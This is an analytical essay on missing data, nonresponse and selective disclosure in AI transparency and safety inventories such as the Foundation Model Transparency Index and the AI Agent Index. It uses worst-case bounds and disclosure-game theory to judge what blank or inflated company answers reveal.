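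Data are missing not at random if whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for known differences between firms. Suppose Mistral read the 100 indicators and declined to respond because it realised it would score badly. Its score would then probably be lower than those of similar firms that responded, so estimating it from theirs would give too high a figure. Nothing published shows that Mistral did this, but it would be hard to rule out. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that data with missing outcomes cannot refute the assumption that those outcomes are missing at random, because the evidence against it would be the missing values themselves.

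### Real differences and reporting effort

The Transparency Index scores six firms that would normally be missing, but they might have earned different scores if they had written reports. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the score gap between firms that wrote reports and firms that declined. Firms that write reports can disclose facts that were not public before, and firms that decline may be less willing to disclose information in general.

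There is good evidence for the first explanation. For 59% of the indicators about the resources used to build a model, only firms that had written their own reports earned a point. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its use. Some of the information, such as an organisation chart of the staff who built the model, is unlikely to be public until somebody asks for it.

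The researchers also missed some public information. When they ran an AI agent on the same six firms, it found information they had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per firm, and missed information they had found for an average of eight. The final reports include what both found, but both may have missed more.

All 13 firms could then respond to their draft scores, and the scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, mostly because firms clarified or added to their disclosures. Anthropic and DeepSeek took part in this stage even though they had written no report, and they have the two highest scores of the six. The other four average only 18. This gap probably exists both because answering the researchers' questions raises a firm's score and because more transparent firms are more willing to answer them.

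Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation by looking at six indicators that a firm can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its model weights or a log of changes to the model. Skill at filling in reports should make little difference to these scores. Firms that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. That is a gap of 18 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 29 on the whole index, which suggests that a little over half of the gap on the whole index reflects a real difference in openness.

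That estimate is fragile, however, because six indicators are too few to divide the 29-point gap with any confidence. Every firm earned the points for two of them, a change log and terms of use, so those two can't separate the groups. On the other four, the gap is equivalent to 28 points out of 100, almost as large as the gap on the whole index.

The 13-point bias therefore comes partly from how the researchers scored the firms that declined. If writing a report would have added ten points to each of those firms' scores, the average for all 13 firms would have been 45, and the average for the seven that did write reports would have overstated it by 9 points instead of 13.

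### The lowest and highest possible averages

The other ten firms that the team contacted have no scores at all. Worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest values that a figure could take, given every possible value of the missing data. Charles Manski, an economist who has developed the method since the late 1980s, fills in every missing value with the minimum and then with the maximum. The 13 known scores add up to 529, so the bounds for all 23 firms are:

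Lowest average: (529 + 10 × 0) ÷ 23 = 23.0

Highest average: (529 + 10 × 100) ÷ 23 = 66.5

The range is 43.5 points wide because 10 of the 23 firms (43.5%) are missing and each could score anything from 0 to 100. If the researchers had scored only the firms that wrote reports, the range would have run from 16.5 to 86.0. Their desk research on six unwilling firms narrowed it by 26 points without any assumption about the 10 firms still missing.

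Critics often say that such wide ranges are useless. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because the results were so conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still accept conclusions that rest on weak ones. He thinks researchers give single figures too readily because the public and their own profession reward definite answers.

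The bounds can also show how extreme the missing firms would have to be for a particular claim to hold. The firms that wrote reports averaged 54, which lies inside the range, so the bounds alone don't rule out that average for the whole list. But for all 23 firms to average 54, the ten without scores would have to average almost 72, and only IBM and Writer scored that high. It is very unlikely that ten firms, none of which agreed to write a report, would average about the same as the second-best score in the index.

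Reasoning of this kind narrows the range. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, show that if the missing group's average must lie within a certain interval, the width of the final range equals that interval's width multiplied by the missing share. The table applies this formula to the ten firms.

| Assumption about the ten firms without scores | Average for all 23 firms |
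|---|---|
| None | 23.0 to 66.5 |
| Their average is within the range of all 13 scores (14 to 95) | 29.1 to 64.3 |
| Their average is within the range of the six firms that wrote no report (14 to 46) | 29.1 to 43.0 |
| Their average equals that of the six firms that wrote no report (25) | 33.9 |
| Their average equals that of all 13 firms (40.7) | 40.7 |

The third row is the most useful because it cuts the width of the range from 43.5 points to 14 and its assumption is easy to defend. The ten firms wrote no report, so their average is probably similar to the scores of the six other firms that wrote none. A few of the ten could still score well above 46, because the assumption restricts only their average.

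There is some evidence against this assumption. In the 2023 edition, when researchers compiled the information for every company, Stability AI, one of the ten, scored well above the average of 37, and Cohere, another of the ten, scored near it. The assumption could still hold if most of the others scored lower, but anyone who believes the ten include several very open companies has reason to reject it and would have to return to a wider range.

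Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The last two rows of the table each give a single number, but only by assuming that the ten firms exactly match some other group on average, and there is no reason to believe they do. Anyone who reports the scored firms' average as the industry average is making the assumption in the final row, usually without saying so.

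The assumption in the third row also determines which missing score is being estimated. Microsoft, for instance, might have earned one score by writing its own report and a lower one if researchers had searched for its disclosures. The range from 14 to 46 comes from firms that wrote no report, so it applies to the lower score, while the worst-case bounds cover both.

### Missing data is not sampling error

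The uncertainty in the list's average score comes from the ten missing scores and from any mistakes in the other 13. The usual formula for a margin of error measures neither. Applied to the 13 scores, it gives a 95% margin of about 15 points either way, but this reflects only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from drawing a random sample instead of studying everyone. Wan and colleagues contacted every company on their list, so if all 23 had scores, the average for the list would have no sampling error.

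Missing responses can greatly distort the picture even when researchers draw a sample. In a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from summer 2024, 1,532 registered voters took part, but only about 1.4% of those approached responded. The conventional margin of error is 2.5 points. Without assumptions about nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski put the total margin at 49.3 points, so almost any result is consistent with the poll. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would shrink the sampling error but leave the total margin essentially unchanged.

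Most of the poll's apparent precision comes from what the pollster assumes about people who didn't answer. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents supported Donald Trump, the total margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If nonrespondents' support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower than respondents', it falls to 5.1 points.

### Which firms are on the list

Even if all 23 firms had responded fully, the results would describe only those 23. Wan and colleagues chose prominent companies, with some attention to variety, and left out universities and nonprofits. They then chose six of the 16 firms that wrote no report and scored them anyway. They picked Anthropic and xAI because their models were among the most advanced, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. These reasons are sensible, but they don't make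 the six firms representative of all 16. Leaving out Midjourney alone would have raised the published average from 40.7 to 42.9.

The choice of firms also makes the trend look worse. The average fell by 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but for the nine firms scored in both, it fell by between five and six points, from about 55 to 49. Seven of the nine lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16.

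The rest of the fall comes from changes in which firms have scores. Five firms from 2024 that had averaged more than 60 dropped out, which lowered the average by about three points. The four firms that the team scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered it by another 8.5. These changes therefore account for about two-thirds of the apparent decline in transparency, and the new indicators may account for some of the remainder.

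The AI Agent Index has a similar limit, because its entry criteria favour large and prominent developers. Such developers can more easily afford outside safety tests, and more people are likely to ask them for the results. The share of agents with documented tests may therefore be even lower among the 65 candidates that the team left out. Response rates and worst-case bounds for the 30 included agents would not show this difference.

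## What does a blank answer mean?

A firm listed in an inventory can still have blank answers. Some come from item nonresponse, when a firm skips a question, and others from desk research that found nothing to enter. A blank can mean that the firm doesn't have the practice, that it has the practice but hasn't disclosed it, that researchers missed the disclosure, or that the question doesn't apply.

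A blank answer can mean that a company did not do something, or that it did and kept it private. In 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not tested GPT-5.5 with task-specific fine-tuning, in which evaluators train a model to excel at something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. Companies rarely announce the tests they skip, so without the institute's survey this answer would probably have been blank. In autumn 2025, Anthropic told the institute that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, so a researcher using only public documents would not have found it. Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework.

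Researchers also overlook information, as Wan and colleagues did with the six firms they researched themselves. Some questions don't apply to every firm, so Staufer and colleagues mark Anthropic's parent company as "Not applicable" because Anthropic doesn't have one.

### How the AI Agent Index labels its blanks

In the 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index, researchers wrote "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available, without defining the difference. "None" under external red-teaming could therefore mean that no such testing had taken place, or only that the researchers had found no report of it.

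Staufer and colleagues replaced these with three labels in 2025. Each calls for different treatment when somebody counts how many agents have a practice.

| Label in 2025 | Meaning | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| None found | The researchers found no public information | Could be yes or no |
| None | The researchers confirmed that there is nothing | No |
| Not applicable | The question is irrelevant to this agent | Leave the agent out of the total |

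The new labels let readers calculate how far the blanks could change a result. Suppose that, of 30 agents, 5 have the practice, 3 are marked "None", 2 "Not applicable" and 20 "None found". Excluding the 2 marked "Not applicable", the true share lies between 5 of 28 (18%) and 25 of 28 (89%). With the 2024 labels, all 25 blanks would be ambiguous, and the range would be 17% to 100%. The improvement is modest because most of the blanks are still "None found", but three now count as evidence that the practice is absent.

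The labels are less clear in practice than in their definitions. The team's guide told annotators to write "None found" when they were confident that the information didn't exist, and "UNSURE" when it might exist somewhere. Under the published definition, "None found" means only that the researchers found nothing. "None" is also missing from the guide's list of standard markers and from the instructions for the language model that checked the entries, so some confirmed absences may have been recorded as "None found". Because absences are hard to confirm from public documents, it is safest to treat every "None found" as unknown.

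### Blanks cluster on safety

In the 2025 Index, 56% of safety cells are blank, compared with about 8% of other cells. The 8% figure assumes that the 227 blanks in the whole table include all 135 safety blanks, which leaves 92 blanks among the other 1,110 cells.

The two counts might not overlap completely. For instance, the safety count could include cells marked "None" that the overall count leaves out, in which case more than 92 of the 227 blanks would lie outside the safety columns. But even if all 227 did, the blank rate in those other columns would be only 20%, so the gap between safety and everything else would remain. The team has published every cell in a spreadsheet, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

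The gap also remains if we leave out the column for known incidents, where a blank may be good news. Staufer and colleagues list incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. Even if the other 22 cells in that column are all blank, removing it leaves 113 blanks in the remaining 210 safety cells, or 54%.

Blanks were also concentrated on safety in the 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index. Of its 67 systems, 70% had public documentation and 49% had publicly released code. Only 19% had a public safety policy, 9% had reported external safety evaluations and 7% internal ones.

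Outside the safety columns, the 2025 blanks are most common in the section on how agents deal with other people and websites. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. For 16, they found no clear statement on matters such as whether the agent obeys websites' instructions to stay away, a question that has already led to lawsuits. Developers publish prices because they can't sell agents without them, but few customers reject an agent because its developer is vague about sandboxing.

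### When silence should count as bad news

According to a well-known argument, a firm with nothing to hide would not leave the cell blank. Two economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

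Suppose five firms have safety ratings from 1 to 5. Each knows its own rating and can prove it to customers for free, but can't lie. Customers know the range of ratings and value a silent firm at the average rating of the silent firms.

1. If every firm is silent, customers assume a rating of 3, so the firms rated 4 and 5 gain by disclosing.
2. The silent firms are now rated 1, 2 and 3, and customers assume a rating of 2. The firm rated 3 gains by disclosing.
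3. Customers now assume that a silent firm is rated 1.5, so the firm rated 2 discloses.
4. Only the firm rated 1 is still silent, and customers can work out why.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI agents, the 25 agents without published internal safety results would all be tied for the worst results. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

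Disclosure may harm the firm that discloses. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied managers whose disclosures could help their competitors, and found that they reveal only news good enough to outweigh the harm. Suppose that each of the five firms loses 1.2 points by disclosing. The firm rated 5 still discloses, because it ends up with 3.8 instead of 3. Customers then assume that a silent firm is rated 2.5, so the firm rated 4 discloses to get 2.8. The assumed rating falls to 2, but the firm rated 3 would get only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The silent firms therefore include a middling one as well as the two worst. An AI developer that discloses a weakness could face lawsuits over it or attackers who exploit it.

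Customers may also doubt that the firm has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this doubt lets firms with bad news hide among firms with no news. Suppose only five of ten firms have tested their products and know their ratings, which again run from 1 to 5. The other five have no results and can't prove it, but their true ratings average 3. If the tested firms rated 1 and 2 keep quiet, the seven silent firms average (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7, or about 2.6, so the firm rated 2 is better off silent and the firm rated 3 is better off disclosing.

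Dye's argument applies much better to the results of a safety evaluation than to whether one took place. Outsiders may not know whether HubSpot has results to publish, but HubSpot knows whether it ran a test. If a developer doesn't say whether it ran an evaluation, the more likely reasons are cost or that nobody important has asked.

Unravelling also depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

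Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. When a sender stayed silent, receivers were not suspicious enough and on average guessed too high. Senders expected this, so withholding low numbers made sense for them. Receivers learned to be more sceptical if they repeatedly saw the true numbers afterwards.

Readers of an inventory rarely get that kind of feedback, because nobody fills in the blanks later. They may therefore be too generous to silent firms. But senders in the experiment always knew the number and could reveal it for free, so their silence had fewer innocent explanations than an AI developer's. Readers can also be too harsh. The AI Agent Index home page, for example, reported 23 blanks as 23 agents that "have no third-party testing".

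### How much a blank should change a reader's mind

How suspicious a reader should be of a blank answer depends on how often firms that have a practice disclose it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm runs a safety evaluation, then learns that the firm has published nothing about one. Suppose also that firms never claim evaluations they haven't run, and that the reader would have seen anything published.

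Out of 100 such firms, 50 run an evaluation. If 60% of those publish, 30 disclose and 20 stay silent, along with the 50 that have nothing to publish. Of the 70 silent firms, 20 run an evaluation, so the probability falls from 50% to 29%. If only 20% publish, 40 of the 90 silent firms run an evaluation, and the probability falls only to 44%. In general:

P(evaluation | silence) = π(1 − d) ÷ (1 − πd)

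Here π is the reader's probability before learning of the silence, and d is the fraction of evaluating firms that publish. The starting probability matters at least as much as the publication rate.

| Starting probability | After silence, if 60% publish | After silence, if 20% publish |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% |
| 90% | 78% | 88% |

A blank answer should lead to different conclusions about different firms. If a large AI laboratory with a well-known safety team leaves a question about evaluations blank, it probably still runs them. A blank from a small company that builds workflow software on another company's model is more likely to mean that it runs none.

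A blank answer is even weaker evidence when researchers miss some publications. If 60% of evaluating firms publish but researchers find only 80% of those publications, a blank answer lowers the probability that a firm evaluates from 50% to 34%. If researchers found every publication, the probability would fall to 29%.

There is little data on real publication rates, but the Safety Index survey hints at the rate for one practice. In autumn 2025, four companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs was public, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs was not, a publication rate of 50%. Google DeepMind's evidence was Google's general code of conduct, and in 2026 the institute did not list the company among those that had published a whistleblowing policy. If Google DeepMind's policy is counted as unpublished, the 2025 rate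 falls to 25%. Firms that ignored the survey probably publish even less.

### What five disclosures out of 30 can show

Staufer and colleagues found internal safety results for five of the 30 agents. If those disclosures are accurate, the worst-case bounds on the share of agents with internal evaluations are:

Lowest share: 5 ÷ 30 = 17%

Highest share: (5 + 25) ÷ 30 = 100%

The finding is compatible with almost nobody in the industry evaluating agents, or with everybody doing so. It is even less informative about developers, because the four agents with their own system cards come from only three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those four are among the five agents with published results, the five come from three or four of the 22 developers. The range for developers would then start at 14% or 18% and still end at 100%.

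An assumption about publication rates still leaves a wide range. If between 20% and 60% of evaluated agents have published results, as in the invented example, and the researchers found all of them, we can divide the 17% (5 of 30 agents) by each rate. The true share of agents that were evaluated is then between 28% and 83%, or about 8 to 25 of the 30.

The true figure is probably well below 100%. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and a company building on one of these may think the model's developer has already done the safety testing. Staufer and colleagues also found that enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. These are good reasons to suspect that many of the 25 blanks are real absences, but they don't establish how many.

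### Should silence score zero?

Wan and colleagues generally give a developer no point for an indicator on which it discloses nothing. This is right for a transparency score, because the developer has told the public nothing, whatever it does in private. The rule also stops firms from raising their scores by disclosing selectively. If the average left out blanks, a firm could disclose ten flattering facts, skip the other 90 indicators and score 100%.

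Scoring a blank answer as zero also penalises silence, which pushes firms towards the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. If readers are too generous to silent firms, as the experiment suggests, a visible zero corrects for this without readers having to infer anything from the silence. A firm that objects to its zero can usually raise it by publishing a document.

The same rule can mislead in a measure of practice, because it records an undisclosed evaluation as no evaluation. In a column for known incidents, a zero would even penalise an agent for having a clean record.

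Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 governance and accountability grades disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation either. All three companies got an F, which may partly reflect their silence.

National rules make blank answers harder to interpret. The institute notes that China's binding rules include security assessments before release, although none explicitly addresses the extreme risks from the most advanced models. A Chinese developer could complete an assessment for the regulator and publish nothing about it. A score of zero would then be fair in a comparison of public transparency but wrong in a comparison of how much testing firms do.

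Both kinds of inventory could give a blank zero transparency points and separately record whether the practice is absent or just undisclosed. The labels in the 2025 Agent Index already make that distinction. Journalists and policymakers would then have less excuse for claiming that a company does no testing because its transparency score is low.

Some of the most serious gaps don't appear as blank answers because the inventory has no column for them. The institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, since companies rarely disclose this. It grades them on related risks that they do discuss, so no company loses marks directly for its silence about weight security.

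### What companies skipped in the Safety Index survey

Blanks are also common among firms that take part. The Future of Life Institute tells companies they may skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient to answer. The table counts the answers the institute published from the five companies that returned its 2026 survey. It excludes the optional comments box and any follow-up questions that didn't apply because of a company's earlier answers.

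| Part of the survey | Answers given | Answers possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of whistleblowing policies | 33 | 42 | 79% |
| Details of external testing | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Internal use of models | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 28 | 40 | 70% |

The figure for whistleblowing overstates how much the companies answered, because Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the detailed questions by answering "No changes since last year". If those questions count as blanks, all the companies together gave 33 of 70 possible answers, or 47%.

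The meaning of "No changes" also depends on what the company said in the previous survey. Google DeepMind had answered detailed questions about who could report concerns and how it would protect them, so its 2026 answer refers to that information. Z.ai had chosen "Prefer not to answer", so the institute's 2025 appendix has no information for its 2026 answer to refer to. The two companies' answers look the same to anyone who reads only the 2026 survey.

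Z.ai's blanks on whistleblowing are a refusal, but it has other blanks that mean "Not applicable". It said it had not commissioned independent testing before release, so the survey skipped the questions about how much access the testers had and whether they could publish their findings.

The three companies that responded to the whistleblowing section all said which concerns their policies cover and whether they protect people who report in good faith. Only one gave its deadlines for responding to a report. Two answered the question about contract clauses that could stop staff from speaking out about safety.

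Companies were least forthcoming about their internal use of AI models, with only two answering each of the three questions about it. OpenAI gave one unflattering answer, saying that outside testers had finished their work only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. Four companies said that they used outside testers, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind described how independent those testers were.

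A skipped survey question is usually stronger evidence of an unfavorable answer than a blank from desk research. The company has seen the question, knows or can find out the answer, and can often tick "none". Two companies did so in 2025, admitting that their whistleblowing policies set no deadlines. Even so, a company may skip a question because the right person was on holiday or a lawyer hadn't approved the answer in time.

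Some answers are so vague that they are nearly blank. In 2025, xAI said outsiders had tested its model before release but didn't give the names the survey asked for. It also said it had a private whistleblowing policy but left out the explanation the survey requested. In 2026, Anthropic answered a question about its emergency response plans by linking to three sets of documents instead of choosing from the list of measures.

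The 2026 survey also asked companies how many technical staff work on each safety team. Four companies described their teams, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Anthropic and Meta said they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks. Companies that chose this option were asked to name whatever was still missing, but neither did.

The survey asked whether each company had released the same model version that went through the final safety evaluations. The answer printed for OpenAI refers to "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word. The institute appears to have pasted Google DeepMind's answer into OpenAI's column, so OpenAI's own answer is missing and its cell is effectively blank.

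## Do firms that answer make themselves look safer than they are?

Firms that answer probably look somewhat safer than they are. The published evidence points more to selective answers and loose wording than to lies, but lies are also the hardest of the three for researchers to detect.

Suppose researchers ask a developer whether outside experts test its models before release. The developer could inflate its answer in four ways.

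| Mechanism | The developer's answer | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Yes", although nobody outside the company has tested anything | No |
| Flattering selection | A description of the test on its newest model, with no mention of three models that had none | Yes |
| Vague wording | "We work with external experts throughout development", which could describe a law firm | Yes |
| Practice adopted for the index | "Yes", because it bought a two-day test after reading the question and has no plans to act on the results | Yes |

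A fact-checker who confirmed every word would catch only the first.

### Lies, selections, loose wording and window dressing

Nobody knows how common false answers are. The Future of Life Institute and the Transparency Index team publish each company's answers under its name, so an outright lie is risky because employees who know the truth can read it. But the researchers can't inspect the companies themselves, so they give a false answer the same credit as a true one unless someone exposes it.

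Selective answering is easier to see, because firms answer the less demanding questions far more often. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 firms they scored in 2025 had published evaluations of what their models can do. Only four had evaluated a model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Eight firms listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three published evidence of how well those safeguards work.

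The pattern was similar a year earlier. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that 12 of 14 developers described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them. Five had evaluated the risk of unintentional harm, and four the risk of intentional harm. Firms that wanted to look careful with little effort would answer this way, but so would honest firms that had listed the risks and hadn't yet done the demanding work of measuring them.

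Firms can also choose which product researchers assess. In 2024, each company picked the "flagship" model it would be scored on. Bommasani and colleagues told companies to consider spending, capability and social impact when choosing, but could not confirm the choice, and they acknowledge that a developer might pick its most transparent model.

Developers can earn credit for vague answers when the scoring rules are loose. Under the rules used in 2023 and 2024, a developer could get a point for describing its language model's capabilities as "text generation", which is true of every language model. The researchers usually rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point. They also gave points to developers that explicitly said they do not share a piece of information, because they considered this a kind of transparency. In 2025 Wan and colleagues tightened several indicators, and the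 capabilities indicator now requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for.

A firm that adopts a practice only to satisfy an index creates a different problem, because the inventory correctly records that the practice exists. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies' internal compliance programmes may do little to prevent misconduct while making the company look responsible to courts and regulators. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar case at Meta. It rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. There is no evidence that Meta wrote the policy to satisfy the institute, but a researcher who recorded only that the policy exists would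 miss the ways Meta is said to undermine it.

Some practices are useful even when firms adopt them for an index. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits) for Jurassic-2 while taking part in the 2024 Transparency Index. Customers can use the card whatever the company's reason for writing it.

### A firm corrects the errors that hurt it

Researchers who show a firm its draft entry hope it will correct their mistakes. The firm has a good reason to point out a disclosure they missed but no reason to tell them about a point it did not deserve. Its corrections can therefore be one-sided even if everything it says is true.

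Suppose a firm's disclosures deserve 50 points out of 100. The researchers miss ten of them and wrongly credit four others:

Draft score: 50 − 10 + 4 = 44

The firm points out nine of the ten omissions and says nothing about the four undeserved points:

Final score: 50 − 1 + 4 = 53

The number of wrong cells has fallen from 14 to five, and the total is now three points too high instead of six too low. Contact with the firm has made the entry more accurate but biased it in the firm's favour. If the researchers had instead made five errors in each direction, the draft total would have been right, and a firm that corrected only the five omissions would have raised it to 55.

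In 2025, contact with companies raised Transparency Index scores by an average of 9.71 points. Wan and colleagues sent each firm its draft scores, gave it a week to respond initially, and then discussed the scores by email and video call. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

The average gain of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven firms that wrote their own reports, although the paper doesn't say so. Scores are whole numbers, and no whole number divided by 13 gives 9.71 (126 ÷ 13 is 9.69 and 127 ÷ 13 is 9.77), but 68 ÷ 7 does. If so, the seven firms' average rose from about 44 to 54 after they saw their draft scores, and nearly a fifth of their final points came from this stage.

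Scores would rise like this if firms corrected only the errors that made them look worse, but also if they supplied facts that were really missing. One good reason to believe the second explanation accounts for much of the rise is that the researchers' own errors were mainly failures to find relevant information, as their comparison with an AI agent showed. If most mistakes in a draft are omissions, honest correction will mostly raise scores.

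A second reason is that a firm can use this stage to publish something for the first time. On a transparency index, publishing it raises the score the firm deserves, so the gain is not an error. The third reason is that firms' arguments often failed. Companies revised almost 19 answers each and gained fewer than ten points, so about half of the revisions, or more if some indicators lost points, earned no points.

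None of this rules out the possibility that firms corrected only the errors that hurt their scores, because the 9.71 is a net figure. If firms had been as ready to give up undeserved points as to claim missing ones, some indicators should have lost points during the discussions. The researchers could largely settle this by publishing the gains and losses separately. Many gains and hardly any losses would suggest that undeserved points remained, unless the drafts contained very few.

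Companies also understate their transparency. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found documents that satisfied an indicator even though the company did not think they did. When companies began writing their own reports in 2024, the researchers took omissions at face value and scored them as zero. In many other cases, a developer seemed to have misunderstood the indicator and left out the necessary information. Self-reporting therefore produces errors in both directions, though only those that cost a firm points are likely to prompt a complaint.

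Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents in the 2025 Agent Index, so firms that corrected only the errors that made them look worse can have affected only a few entries. Those four entries may look better than the rest simply because someone checked them for omissions.

### How much of each change in the average is real?

The Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025, but its method also changed both times. The table shows each change for only the firms scored in both years, and then for only the firms that wrote their own reports in both years.

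| Comparison | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms scored each year | +21 | −17 |
| Firms scored in both years | +19 (8 firms) | −6 (9 firms) |
| Firms that wrote their own reports in both years | None | −2 (7 firms) |

The rise in 2024 is the easier of the two to interpret, because the researchers kept the same 100 indicators and standard for awarding a point. The main change was that companies wrote their own reports. Bommasani and colleagues recorded which facts became public for the first time during the process. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores.

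About two-thirds of the 21-point rise was a real increase in disclosure. Without the newly disclosed information, the 2024 average would have been about 44, seven points above 2023. Those seven points came from facts that companies had published since the first edition, facts that the researchers had missed in 2023, newer models, and a different list of firms. The change in firms explains about two points, since the eight firms scored in both years rose by an average of 19 points.

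Hardly any of the rise can be read as a change in practice. Three companies were scored on the same model both times. The score for AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75 because AI21 told the public more about a model that was already built and on sale. Meta's Llama 2 gained six points and OpenAI's GPT-4 gained one. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and that explanation apparently earned it the extra point.

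Scores can also rise because of how a company happens to operate. The share of points earned on data labour (the people hired to write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies on the 2024 list said they used no outside data workers. Among the 11 developers that did not say this, the share was 36%.

The fall in 2025 is much weaker evidence. Most of it comes from changes in the list of firms, and most of the rest comes from a change in who wrote the reports. The seven firms that wrote reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Of the other two firms scored in both years, Anthropic lost five points and Mistral lost 37.

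Some of Mistral's 37-point drop reflects a missing company report and a switch to a closed model. In 2024 the company wrote its own report and was scored on Mistral 7B, which anyone can download. In 2025 it wrote no report, and the researchers scored Medium 3, which Mistral does not release openly. Mistral also disclosed less about its main model in 2025. Its drop accounts for about four of the six points by which the nine-firm average fell.

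Even the two-point fall among the seven firms doesn't reliably measure how their disclosure changed, because more than half of the indicators were new and several old ones had become stricter, so the same disclosures would have earned fewer points. Other changes made points easier to get. For the first time, the researchers gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, probably both because the company became much more open and because it learned how to present what it was already willing to say.

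The 2025 team also began giving points to developers that say they don't have a piece of information and name the party that does. Writer earned every point on usage data and IBM earned four out of five, even though both companies say they lack key information about how customers use their models. The rule is fair, since a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know, but a reader who sees Writer's 100% for usage data will assume that the company has published a lot of it.

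Some prominent developers have nonetheless become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5. Among the seven firms that kept writing reports, the median change in score was −6 points, although large gains at IBM and Writer raised the average. But the evidence doesn't show that disclosure across the industry fell by anything like 17 points.

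### Giving credit for returning the survey

A firm can benefit in two ways from returning the Future of Life Institute's survey. Returning it counts as one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, and the answers serve as evidence in other domains, such as governance and risk assessment.

Returning the survey directly adds little to a firm's grade. If the institute's reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, it would make up a tenth of one of the six domains, or a sixtieth of the overall grade. That is at most 0.07 points on the institute's scale of 0 to 4.3. Small differences can still decide the ranking. In the Summer 2026 edition, Z.ai returned the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not and scored 0.87.

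The indirect gain could be much larger, because the survey covers subjects that companies publish little about. The five firms that returned it took the top five places. Safer firms may be more willing to answer, answering may reveal good practices that would otherwise stay hidden, or the grading may reward firms for taking part. We can't tell from the rankings alone which of these explanations apply.

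Changes in grades since the previous edition are only weak evidence that participation raises grades. Meta began returning the survey and rose from D to D+, while xAI stopped and fell from D to F. But two other firms' grades fell without any change in participation. Z.ai answered both times and went from D to D−, and DeepSeek answered neither time and went from D to F. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework in the meantime, which would have raised its grade anyway.

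There is a reasonable case for counting participation, since the domain concerns information sharing and a company that publicly answers 35 awkward questions is sharing information. But the indicator covers whether a company submitted the survey, and the institute lets companies skip any question. A strategic company would therefore do best by submitting the survey and answering only the questions that suit it. The institute could weaken this incentive by giving credit for the share of relevant questions answered, though some companies would then give vague answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped.

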